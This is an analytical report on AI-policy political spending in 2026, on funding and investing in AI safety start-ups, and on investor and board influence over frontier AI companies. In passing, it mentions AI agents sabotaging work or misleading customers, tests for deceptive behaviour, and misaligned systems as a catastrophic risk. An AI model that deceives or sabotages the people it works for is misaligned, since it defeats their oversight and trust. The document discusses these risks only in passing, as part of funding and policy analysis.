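Staff at AI companies also gave directly to campaigns. Transformer found 302 such donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. Donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, which implies that there were about 70 of them. OpenAI employees gave a little over $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them appeared to work on safety.

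Candidates generally prefer money given directly to their campaigns over super PAC spending. A campaign can use the money to hire staff or hold rallies, and it controls what its own advertisements say. A super PAC pays its own staff first, and then has to guess what would help because it can't coordinate with the candidate. If it makes an embarrassing mistake, the candidate may get the blame.

The main drawback of giving directly to candidates is the legal cap on each gift. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, received $186,000 from Anthropic employees in those months, more than any other candidate. Super PACs that favoured AI safety eventually spent about a hundred times as much on his race. The employees' gifts would have mattered as much only if each dollar given directly had the effect of about a hundred super PAC dollars.

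More donors could narrow that gap. Astral Codex Ten calculates that a thousand people giving $7,000 each would provide $7 million, as much hard money as almost any cause can raise. Organising them is the difficult part, because donors who choose separately will spread their gifts over many races or all give to the same famous candidate.

Anthropic also set up a traditional PAC, AnthroPAC, in April. Employees fund it voluntarily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). When Transformer checked, the PAC had raised about $119,000 and had not yet chosen any candidates to support.

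### The Bores primary

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in October 2025. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it. Leading the Future named him its first target a month later, and its ads attacked the RAISE Act for adding to a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

The attacks helped Bores at first. Weigel notes that he was far from leading a crowded field when the group singled him out, and he used the attention to present himself as the candidate the industry feared. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, published shortly before the vote, the advertisements, mailings and text messages from both sides had mainly raised his profile.

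Leading the Future's network accounted for all $8 million spent against Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that his supporters spent $19 million, and NDTV Profit attributes $15 million of that to Public First. Other donors probably explain most of the difference. For example, the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded a super PAC that had spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores by mid-June.

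Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. He had been the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, he told both AI camps that he would not take direction from them. He also promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

By the formula above, neither network got much for its money. Leading the Future may have lowered Bores's chance of winning, but the alternative to him had similar views on AI. Public First would have gained an expert in Congress if Bores had won, but Lasher's promise makes his defeat a smaller loss. Both sides seem to have cared more about the message to other politicians than about the seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input will become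 a target. Public First wanted to show that it would protect those politicians, which is harder to believe after it spent $15 million and lost.

Leading the Future won, but its campaign provoked a backlash. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, which included the primary, and its organisers credited anger at the industry's super PACs. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give the same again, but withdrew the second gift after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing the New York Times, dates the withdrawal to September.

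The organisers' explanation is convenient for them, and Brockman may have had other reasons. But the two sums total $45 million. If even half of that was a reaction to the Bores campaign, it was nearly three times the $8 million that Leading the Future had spent.

Sources also disagree about how much the Brockmans gave. HR NEWS reports that the couple gave $25 million to Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that they gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. The larger figure may include gifts to other groups or the money that Brockman later withheld.

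### Why the November win rates say little

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of their races, and those backed by Public First won 59%. These win rates reflect how the groups chose candidates much more than how their spending affected the results.

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, and 41 of them won. If each had an 85% chance of winning without help, about 41 would have won even if the network had spent nothing. That assumption is realistic, because most of the candidates it supported in November were running in what looked like safe seats. By The Intercept's count, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

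The groups also favoured candidates who were already ahead in their primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes Leading the Future's plan to spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in Republican-held districts, two of whom President Trump had already endorsed. When a candidate Trump endorsed wins, the super PAC can claim credit, though his support probably contributed more to the win.

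A national swing to the Democrats then changed results everywhere. American Mission spent more than $500,000 supporting each of two candidates who lost to Democrats, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. The most surprising defeat was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Reported industry spending on her ranges from over $2 million to $4.8 million, depending on whether it includes Building the Future, a newer super PAC linked to the same network. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost, but its Democratic candidates did better. In a strong year for Republicans, both patterns might have reversed even if the money had the same effect.

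A fairer test would compare each candidate with others of the same party, in similar districts, who received no AI money. Even this test could detect only a large effect, because the groups supported so few candidates.

Money is more likely to have mattered in close primaries. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, narrowly won her primary in March with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so keeping her in Congress may be worth more to Public First than keeping an ordinary member.

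Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law, won a House seat in San Francisco. California puts the two leading candidates on the November ballot whatever their party, and Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat, so voters could not choose by party. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, estimated that one reported contribution by Public First Action could exceed everything Chan's campaign had raised. Kalla and Broockman's results do not rule out persuasion in this kind of race. But Wiener was already well known in the city, and nobody has shown that he needed the money.

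### Access, fear and public anger

Leading the Future may have bought more access than its opponents, since it supported nearly three times as many candidates and most of them are now in Congress. NDTV Profit notes that access is especially useful to a group that mainly wants to stop or weaken bills.

But some of the candidates Leading the Future helped have not adopted its views. Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, received over $2 million in support from the super PAC and then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won. Others are closer to the network's position. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, said that federal law must preserve American innovation. He might have said so without that support, and his votes will be better evidence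 than his statement.

The network's choice of advertisements may also have reduced its influence over the winners. Its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, praised him as a Trump conservative and did not mention AI directly. That is a sensible way to win a Republican primary, but it gives the winner no reason to think that local voters want lighter AI rules.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because the evidence would be bills that legislators never introduced. Dozens of state legislators may have watched the Bores race and decided to work on something else. The visible evidence points the other way. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress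 to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear that Fairshake created in 2024 depended on voters not caring about crypto.

How much voters care about AI is disputed. In a survey that Rogelberg reported in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. Exit polls in November found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Voters may have come to care more over the summer, but the questions also differ. People who would not rank AI near the top of a list may still call it a major factor when asked about it directly, especially if the question also covers data centres and one is planned near their home.

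The exit polls also can't separate anger at AI from anger at the industry's political spending. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Those voters might have felt the same if Leading the Future had never existed. But Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, evidently saw a risk in the association. He distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not give again.

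Money from the safety side can cause the same trouble. Bores's opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of serving billionaires, and Lasher's supporters cheered when he rejected both camps. According to Transformer, Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who leads an AI safety advocacy group, said candidates want their own campaigns fully funded before outside groups start to help.

### Donors whom voters cannot identify

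No public record shows that either Anthropic or OpenAI paid for the Bores race, although Rogelberg's article and much of the press described it as a fight between the two companies. Anthropic had forbidden the use of its gift in elections, and Leading the Future's money came from Brockman personally, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors.

Much of the money supporting Bores came from undisclosed donors. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, while the super PAC was spending heavily on his race, and Manhattan voters could not find out who had supplied the money. Leading the Future's donors can likewise fund issue advertisements anonymously through Build American AI.

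Secrecy protects donors from retaliation, a concern for people whose companies depend on government contracts. A funder who doesn't need that protection can give to the super PAC directly, as Amodei and other Anthropic employees did, and be named in the federal filings.

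## When does an investment achieve something that would not have happened anyway?

An investment in a safety start-up makes a difference only if it gives the company more money, better terms or more useful help than it would otherwise have had. A promising company can usually find another investor, so investing in one may add little, even if it looks like a cheap way to do good because investors may get their money back with a profit.

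### The company's effect and the investor's effect

Paul Brest and Kelly Born's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) distinguishes the good a company does (enterprise impact) from what an investor's money adds to it (investment impact). Suppose a company sells software that detects when an AI agent is sabotaging its work. The enterprise impact is the harm the software prevents, minus the harm a competitor's product would have prevented anyway. The investment impact is how much of this would have been lost if the investor had kept the money, which can be nothing even if the company is very useful.

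Brest and Born think that buying shares in a large listed company does not change what the company achieves, because the buyer usually pays another shareholder and the company gets none of the money. Small private companies are different because ordinary investors may not know about them, or may find the deal too small to be worth researching. Someone who understands the field can then invest at a normal rate of return and still add something. For example, an AI safety specialist might recognise good research that a general venture capitalist would miss. Many funds promise both market returns and social impact, but Brest and Born doubt that many deliver both.

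Investors can also contribute advice, contacts and pressure. Acumen Fund put $1.5 million into Dial 1298 for Ambulance, an Indian ambulance service, and got a seat on its board. It used the seat to press for changes that led more of the poorest residents to use the service. Help like this counts as the investor's impact only if no other investor would have provided it.

Some signs of additionality are visible when the deal is made. 2° Investing Initiative (2023) gives examples such as offering terms or an amount that the company probably couldn't get elsewhere, and leading an early funding round when no one else will. An investor who joins a round that already has too many buyers has probably just replaced one of them.

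Choi, responding to Brest and Born, argues that whether a particular investor made the difference matters much less than solving problems as broadly and quickly as possible. That view is reasonable for someone trying to build a whole market, but a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between a stake and a grant, which requires estimating what each would add.

### The cost of a $5 million stake

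The concession is the expected return an investor gives up compared with an ordinary investment of equal risk. Brest and Born treat it as a hidden grant. It is the true cost of the investment, because the investor can expect to recover the rest of the money's value.

Suppose a charitable foundation buys a $5 million stake in a safety start-up and plans to sell it after seven years. It expects to earn 10% a year, but could expect 15% from other equally risky start-ups.

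- Expected value of the stake after seven years: $5 million × 1.10⁷ = $9.74 million
- Expected value of the ordinary investment: $5 million × 1.15⁷ = $13.30 million
- Shortfall: $13.30 million − $9.74 million = $3.56 million
- Concession in today's money: $3.56 million ÷ 1.15⁷ = $1.34 million

Suppose also that there is a 75% chance that other investors would have filled the round. They might be more optimistic about the company, or might accept a low return for the same reasons as the foundation. On average, then, the foundation provides $1.25 million that the start-up would not otherwise have had.

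The foundation could instead give $1.34 million to a research charity. If there is a 40% chance that another donor would have paid, the grant adds $0.80 million on average.

| Use of the money | Chance that someone else would have paid | Average extra money for the recipient | Extra money per dollar of net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million stake | 25% | $3.75 million | $2.80 |
| $5 million stake | 75% | $1.25 million | $0.93 |
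| $5 million stake | 95% | $0.25 million | $0.19 |
| $1.34 million grant | 40% | $0.80 million | $0.60 |

The stake provides more extra money than the grant if the chance that others would have invested is below 84%. But this assumes a dollar does as much for safety at the start-up as at the charity. If the start-up spends half its money on sales staff and features unrelated to safety, the extra $1.25 million pays for only about $0.63 million of safety work, and the grant is better.

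The calculation also assumes that money returned in seven years is worth its full market value to the foundation. A funder who thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out may value that money less. If the foundation values it at half, the stake's net cost rises to $3.17 million and the stake adds only $0.39 per dollar.

Grants and investments also differ in what happens to the money that the foundation displaces. A donor whose gift is no longer needed may well fund another safety charity, but a venture capitalist who loses a place in a safety start-up's funding round will probably invest in a company that has nothing to do with safety.

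For individuals who invest taxable money, impact investing compares less favourably with donating than it does for a foundation. They can deduct a gift to charity but not a return they chose to give up. A donor in the top tax bracket could give a charity close to $2 million for the same net cost as the $5 million stake.

The gap of five percentage points in the example is realistic. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) found in *Impact investing* that venture capital funds with a social goal earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than traditional ones. They estimated from investors' choices between funds that investors were willing to accept 2.5 to 3.7 points less, so investors may not have expected the full shortfall. A low return also doesn't prove that a fund did any good, since a badly managed fund earns less too.

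Even a deliberate concession may benefit the wrong people. It can go to other investors or the company's managers, according to another article in Stanford Social Innovation Review. If the foundation pays too much for each share, the start-up still receives $5 million, but its founders keep a larger part of the company. This makes the founders richer without necessarily paying for any more safety work.

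### Companies that ordinary investors pass over

A concession achieves most when it determines whether a project happens. Suppose a start-up needs $5 million, but ordinary investors think the stake they would get is worth only $4.5 million. They refuse, so the company never starts. An investor willing to accept an expected loss of $500,000 can make the whole $5 million project possible.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) recommend funding projects of this kind. They argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little because other investors will step in. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp reach a related result using a model where profit-seeking investors have unlimited money. They find that a socially responsible fund can make firms less harmful only if its rules let it give up some financial return to reduce harm.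 The fund must also measure that reduction against what the firm would have done without it.

Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, model investors competing to own socially valuable assets. They identify strategies that have more impact than the most common ones and also earn higher returns. Competition may explain how a strategy can do both. When many investors want a company because they admire its product, they bid up its price, and most of them add nothing because others would have invested without them. An equally useful company that few investors have noticed costs less and needs the money more.

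Green and Roth also find that a firm can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. One likely reason is that profits attract ordinary investors, who have far more money than impact investors do. A safety start-up that gives away its product may therefore help fewer people than one that charges for it and grows.

Husk Power Systems, an Indian company that makes electricity from rice husks, had little access to ordinary capital when it started. According to Brest and Born, the Shell Foundation made it four grants between 2008 and 2011, and social investors lent it $1.65 million on easy terms in 2009. By 2012 it supplied electricity to 200,000 people and had raised $5 million by selling shares, though impact investors still led that round. The earliest money probably made the most difference, because the company had the fewest other sources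 of funding then.

Rittenberg summarises a study which found that companies with impact investors are more likely than others to be among the first 10 to 40 businesses in their field. Many AI safety start-ups are that early. But the study also found that impact investors are generally less active in information technology, and often invest in industries that attract less profit-seeking money. AI has no general shortage of such money, so a safety investor needs a specific reason to think a particular start-up can't get it.

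### Why refusing to invest usually changes little

Some investors try to influence companies by selling or refusing to buy their shares. When one shareholder sells to another, the company's bank balance doesn't change. Divestment can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price and so raises the cost of capital, the return that the company must offer people to invest in it. Fewer of the company's projects are then worth pursuing.

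Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the size of this effect with a short formula:

change in cost of capital ≈ P × V × [γ ÷ (1 − γ)] × (1 − ρ²)

P is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, and V is the fraction of the stock market that the divesting investors avoid. The fraction of all invested wealth that these investors own is γ, while ρ measures how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. Using US data, Berk and van Binsbergen set P at 6%, V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93:

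6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment raises a company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. For a company raising $1 billion, that is about $45,000 a year. The effect is small because the avoided shares behave much like other shares, so a tiny discount persuades other investors to hold more of them. Even if a third of investors divested, the increase would be only about 0.11 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially responsible investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

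They also measured how share prices changed when companies entered or left a stock index for socially responsible investors between 2002 and 2021. They estimated that joining the index raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, an effect they could not distinguish from zero.

The size of the effect is still disputed. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, take no side, but an earlier draft of their paper lists several studies suggesting that climate-conscious investors have already changed firms' financing costs. Hartzmark and Shue focus on how firms respond if divestment works. They find that heavily polluting firms pollute more when capital becomes more expensive, while clean firms barely change when it becomes cheaper.

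Hartzmark and Shue's draft compares Travelers, an insurer, with Martin Marietta, which makes building materials and emits about 1,000 times as much carbon per dollar of revenue. Cheaper capital can't make Travelers much cleaner, because it emits so little already. But Martin Marietta had invested in cleaner production, which costs money now and pays off later. If investors made its managers worry about short-term survival, the company might go back to dirtier methods that bring in cash sooner. Hartzmark and Shue calculate that undoing its improvements since 2016 would add about a million tons of carbon a year, 30 times what Travelers emits.

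They found the same pattern across many firms. To check that pollution wasn't driving the financial results, they looked at how each firm responded to good or bad returns elsewhere in its industry, which its own emissions were unlikely to have caused. They caution that divestment may do good in other ways, such as by shrinking dirty firms, so its overall effect isn't necessarily harmful.

An AI company short of money might similarly cut long-term safety research before cutting products that bring in revenue. But this is an analogy from carbon emissions, and cheap capital could also help such a company train dangerous models sooner. The divestment formula is also a weak guide to young private companies, because it assumes a stock market full of willing buyers. A start-up with only three possible investors could suffer badly if one refused to invest. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors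 in listed companies buy shares and vote them, but this strategy raises separate questions at frontier AI companies.

### Venture funds for AI safety

Several small venture funds now specialise in start-ups that aim to make AI safer. The Safe AI Fund, led by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, makes initial investments of $100,000. McKay, in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, reports that it uses a simple agreement for future equity, which turns the money into shares when the company raises more. The agreement values the company at no more than $10 million, so the fund gets roughly 1% or more before later investors dilute its share.

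A $100,000 investment could be decisive for two founders with no other money, but would matter little to a team that Y Combinator was about to accept. The fund also offers weekly meetings with Ralston, coaching on Y Combinator applications and introductions to investors. If this help lets a company raise money from ordinary investors six months sooner, the fund has added six months of progress, even if the company would eventually have succeeded without it. Ralston did not disclose the fund's size or backers.

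Juniper Ventures, which launched its first fund in 2024, invests only in AI assurance, meaning products and services for checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. DNV, a company with a long history of setting standards in safety-critical industries, has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. That fund's first investments were:

- Apollo Research, which began at the MATS fellowship
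- Alien Labs, which works on verifying the identities of people and AI agents
- Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for customers with sensitive data

Apollo's tests for deceptive behaviour relate most directly to the worry that people could lose control of AI. MATS is funded largely by grants, so charitable money helped create a company in which a venture fund could later invest. Workshop Labs may build an excellent product, but keeping customers' data private does less to prevent a catastrophe.

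DNV says its commitment is part of a broader plan to invest in AI assurance, so it has business reasons to want this market to grow. Its interest is encouraging for the start-ups, but it also makes an impact investor easier to replace, because a market that attracts companies like DNV depends less on investors who will accept a low return.

Halcyon combines grants and investments. Its founder, Mike McCormick, left a large venture capital firm partly because he saw venture investment as a "really narrow tool" that couldn't fund policy work, nonprofit research or public communication. In The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick*, he says Halcyon began as a nonprofit that finds talented people, gives them grants and helps them start organisations. It later added a venture fund for problems that a company could solve.

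This structure lets Halcyon choose between a grant and an investment after it has seen the idea. A grant can support someone who is leaving a job to explore a research question, before there is a company to invest in. The fund can then invest if the work leads to a product, though another grant may suit a policy proposal better. The podcast presents Goodfire as a case where career grants led to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model.

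Running both a nonprofit and an investment fund creates a conflict of interest that donors should ask Halcyon about. McCormick says one could almost think of the nonprofit as the fund's "platform team", the staff who help a venture firm's companies find customers and contacts. Charitable grants could therefore raise the value of shares held for private investors. Halcyon could reduce this risk by having people with no stake in the fund approve any grant that would benefit a company the fund has invested in.

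McCormick says that Halcyon has started 16 organisations and helped them raise about $250 million in two years. That is impressive if accurate, but some of the donors and investors would have supported similar work anyway.

### Start-ups whose customers may depend on new laws

Some safety products have few buyers until a government requires them. Lucid Computing, one of the Safe AI Fund's companies, provides cryptographic proof of where a chip is running an AI model. TamperSec is developing a secure box that can go around AI hardware already installed in a data centre. If the box detects physical tampering, it deletes a secret key that the hardware needs to prove it is intact. Catalyze Impact, a programme that helps new AI safety organisations, says the box could support international agreements that rely on checks built into chips.

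If Congress passes the pending bill that would make exported chips trackable, location checks could become a normal business expense, and ordinary investors would have a good reason to fund companies that provide them. An impact investor makes more of a difference before the law passes, when demand is uncertain. A working product may also help the law pass, because legislators are more willing to require something that exists. But Congress could drop the requirement, and the company could run out of customers.

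TamperSec has received support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and start-up programmes. It sought up to $1.5 million to develop its product and another $500,000 for a method of sharing security test results without revealing how to carry out the attacks. The product could earn money for an investor, but other companies could use the method without paying TamperSec, so a grant may be a better way to fund the method.

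Insurance could create demand without a new law. The AI Underwriting Company, also in the Safe AI Fund's portfolio, is developing insurance standards for AI agents. An insurer that must pay when an agent causes damage has a reason to charge careless customers more, or to refuse them cover. This works best for losses that are fairly common and not too large. An insurer can't set a reliable price for a catastrophe that has never happened, and it can't pay claims that exceed its funds.

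### Must safety make a profit?

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, an opinion article for Transformer, Ralston argues that safety companies must become profitable because philanthropy and regulation alone can't spread their products widely enough. He points to cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, which lets other businesses operate online with confidence. He also notes that people board planes without worrying because decades of work made flying safe. He thinks AI companies will likewise need to earn trust to grow.

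Ralston is right that a business can reach customers that a grant-funded project never would. A charity that writes a good monitoring tool needs new donations to support each additional user, but a company can charge that user. Profit also encourages a company to keep improving the tool after the original researchers have moved on.

But if these companies are good investments, ordinary investors will want them too. Ralston himself writes that people who back safety start-ups today are "chasing returns". As his argument persuades more investors, an impact investor adds less by following it, so the best time to invest is early, before others have understood the market.

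The comparison with aviation is weaker for the most serious risks. Passengers avoid an airline they think is dangerous, so the airline loses money if it neglects safety. Most victims of an AI catastrophe might never have been customers of the company responsible. Ralston accepts much of this objection. He says that profit alone is unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems, permanent authoritarian control through surveillance, or the breakdown of a shared sense of reality. He wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research to address these threats.

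Customers will mostly pay for what helps their own business. A bank wants its AI agent to follow instructions, keep data private and satisfy regulators. A tool that catches an agent misleading a bank might also help prevent a catastrophe by catching more dangerous deception, but the bank has little reason to pay for research on systems far more capable than the one it uses. Chimera Cybersecurity, another Safe AI Fund company, protects small businesses from attacks. That is useful, but a funder worried about humans losing control of AI should not count all of Chimera's growth as progress on that problem.

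The pressure can also change a company after the investment. Brest and Born warn that companies may drift from their mission as they grow and take on investors who care only about returns. They cite criticism of Banco Compartamos, which lends to poor people in Mexico and whose shares were in great demand when it listed in 2007. An AI auditor paid by the companies it tests could drift in a similar way. Vox Capital, a Brazilian investor, addresses the problem by tying part of its profit to a company's social results. AI safety funds could do the same if they can find a result worth measuring, but safety is harder to measure than the number of poor people a company serves.

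Safety tools can also speed up AI development. A method that shows why a model makes mistakes can help its developer build a more capable one, and more reliable agents are easier to sell. One for-profit start-up in Catalyze Impact's 2024–25 programme is building software to automate AI safety research. It admits that the technology has other uses, and plans to keep some of it private for that reason and to protect its lead over competitors. Outsiders will struggle to tell which motive is behind a particular decision. The company also hopes to use its software in other high-stakes fields of research, where it expects to speed up safety work more than other work.

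That start-up was seeking $400,000 and would accept either donations or investments. A donor gives up the whole amount, while an investor might get it back, so investing looks better if the company would do the same work either way. But a donor may be able to ask for a narrower project, with published results and no plans for other markets.

Some work has no suitable customer. More Light, a nonprofit in the same programme, protects people who speak out about wrongdoing at frontier AI companies. The companies could easily afford its services but are very unlikely to want to buy them, and individual whistleblowers usually can't pay, so a grant is the obvious way to fund this work.

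### How a fund could show that it made a difference

The claims about these AI safety funds come largely from people with a financial interest in them. Ralston and McCormick were describing their own funds, and DNV was announcing its own investment. Their accounts help explain what the funds are trying to do, but don't compare the start-ups that got the money with similar ones that didn't.

A fund could provide better evidence with little effort. For each investment, it could record how much of the round others had already promised, whether it led the round and what terms the founders had turned down. It could also follow the start-ups it nearly backed. If most of them quickly raised the same amount from other investors, the fund's money probably added little to the companies it chose.

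Evidence about safety itself would have to come from the customers. An auditor could publish how often its findings led a developer to delay or change a model, and an insurer could report whether customers who met its standards had fewer serious incidents. Revenue is much easier to report, but it would be the same if customers bought the product only to satisfy a regulator and ignored the findings.

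## Can shareholders and board members make a frontier AI company safer?

Companies that train the most capable AI models rarely have trouble finding investors. People who worry about AI have bought stakes in them anyway, because a stake may give its owner a voice inside the company, keep out an investor who cares less about safety, or earn a profit that the owner can spend on AI safety. The profits have been large, at least on paper, but there is much less evidence that safety-minded shareholders or directors have changed what these companies do.

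### What Jaan Tallinn got for his money

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has followed this strategy for longer than almost anyone. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). His investment fund bought about 1% of DeepMind, by his account, and he served on the company's board. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which ended the fund's stake and any influence that came with it. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round.

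On the podcast Manifold, Tallinn said he invests in AI companies to "have a voice in a company and displace investors that do not care". He also keeps his investments small to try to avoid speeding the companies up. His decision to lead Anthropic's round fits poorly with that aim, because a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and gives other investors the confidence to join.

He had mixed feelings about the deal because he liked Anthropic's focus on safety but worried that another competitor would speed up AI development. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy who shared his concerns. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024. Boards keep their debates private, so outsiders can't tell whether Muehlhauser changed any decisions.

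Tallinn's influence faced a public test in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded didn't sign, and Anthropic said it never signs petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He still considered Anthropic the most careful of the leading companies, noting that it had held back its chatbot Claude to address safety concerns. But he no longer thought careful companies could keep AI under control, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

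By 2026 Tallinn had even less influence as a shareholder. In a later interview on Manifold, he said he had played no direct part in persuading Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, a highly capable model, and that each stakeholder has "less and less voice" as the company grows. He called the delay the first serious sign that an AI company might restrain itself.

His dealings with OpenAI suggest that an outsider can be heard without owning a stake. He met regularly with Dario Amodei and others there and offered to fund safety research, but never put money into the company.

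### Did he help to fund the race?

Critics ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it. Tallinn replies that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He believes Anthropic would have raised just as much from venture capitalists without him, perhaps on better terms. If he is right, his money didn't speed up AI development.

That answer leaves out the endorsement that comes with the money. When a well-known safety donor backs a company, researchers who share the donor's fears may feel more comfortable working there, and money from another investor can't replace that effect. Tallinn accepts that "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its early staff, though he isn't sure. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans. He also feared that owning shares would bias him in its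 favour.

Tallinn concedes that the criticism is stronger against a policy than against a single decision. One worried investor who stays out may change nothing, but if all of them stayed out, companies might find it harder to present themselves as the safe choice. Even so, he says a world in which he had declined to invest isn't obviously better.

His reply also makes it harder to claim that he displaced less careful investors. Keeping such an investor out helps only if they would have used their shares to push the company to take more risks. This is plausible for Anthropic's first round, since Tallinn believes the founders wanted to limit venture capital's influence on their early strategy. But the company soon needed far more money than safety donors could provide. It raised $7 billion in the year to mid-2024, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself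 to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

### Profits that arrive when they are needed

The argument about profit is stronger. An ordinary venture capitalist would probably have kept the gains from Anthropic or invested them elsewhere, while Tallinn donates to AI safety. He adds that his philanthropy is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth most.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that $1 million of safety grants does three units of good if progress is fast but only one if it is slow. A donor can choose between two investments with the same average return:

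- An ordinary portfolio pays $2 million either way. The expected good is ½ × (2 × 3) + ½ × (2 × 1) = 4 units.
- An AI stake pays $3 million if progress is fast and $1 million if it is slow. The expected good is ½ × (3 × 3) + ½ × (1 × 1) = 5 units.

The AI stake does 25% more good without earning more on average, assuming that buying it doesn't make fast progress more likely. Shares in a listed chipmaker could provide much the same benefit, so the argument supports owning AI shares in general more than funding a new frontier company.

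The money also has to arrive in time. Tallinn says that being unable to sell his shares has greatly limited his giving, and that his strategy works poorly if dangerous AI is very close. Anthropic's listing will make its shares easier to sell once the lock-up ends.

### The board seat that came with a grant

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat, which funders more often get through an investment. OpenAI didn't depend on the grant's $10 million a year, because its backers had already pledged $1 billion. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money paid for. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

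Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. In that time, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The deal gave OpenAI the computing power to train larger models and gave Microsoft a financial interest in what OpenAI released. Karnofsky may have won safeguards that the deal would have lacked without him, such as firmer control by the nonprofit, but the public record doesn't show what he argued for. The seat didn't keep OpenAI from becoming a commercial competitor, if that was what the funder hoped for.

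### When OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear authority to do so because it ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any OpenAI employee who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them held valuable equity, as TIME points out, and OpenAI's $80 billion valuation seemed likely to collapse. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman then left the board.

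The employees succeeded because OpenAI couldn't replace them. A company that loses nearly all its researchers in a week may not survive. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable, because the researchers could have continued their work elsewhere. Anyone designing a board to protect safety has to consider whether the staff would support it in a crisis, and whether the staff's shares give them a reason not to.

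The episode doesn't prove that every such board is powerless, because a better-prepared one might have won. The directors gave the public and the staff almost no explanation and hadn't secured support for a replacement. The episode was also a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says an independent review found a breakdown in trust. The review did not conclude that worries about product safety had led to the dismissal.

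### Who controls OpenAI now?

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's announcement, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

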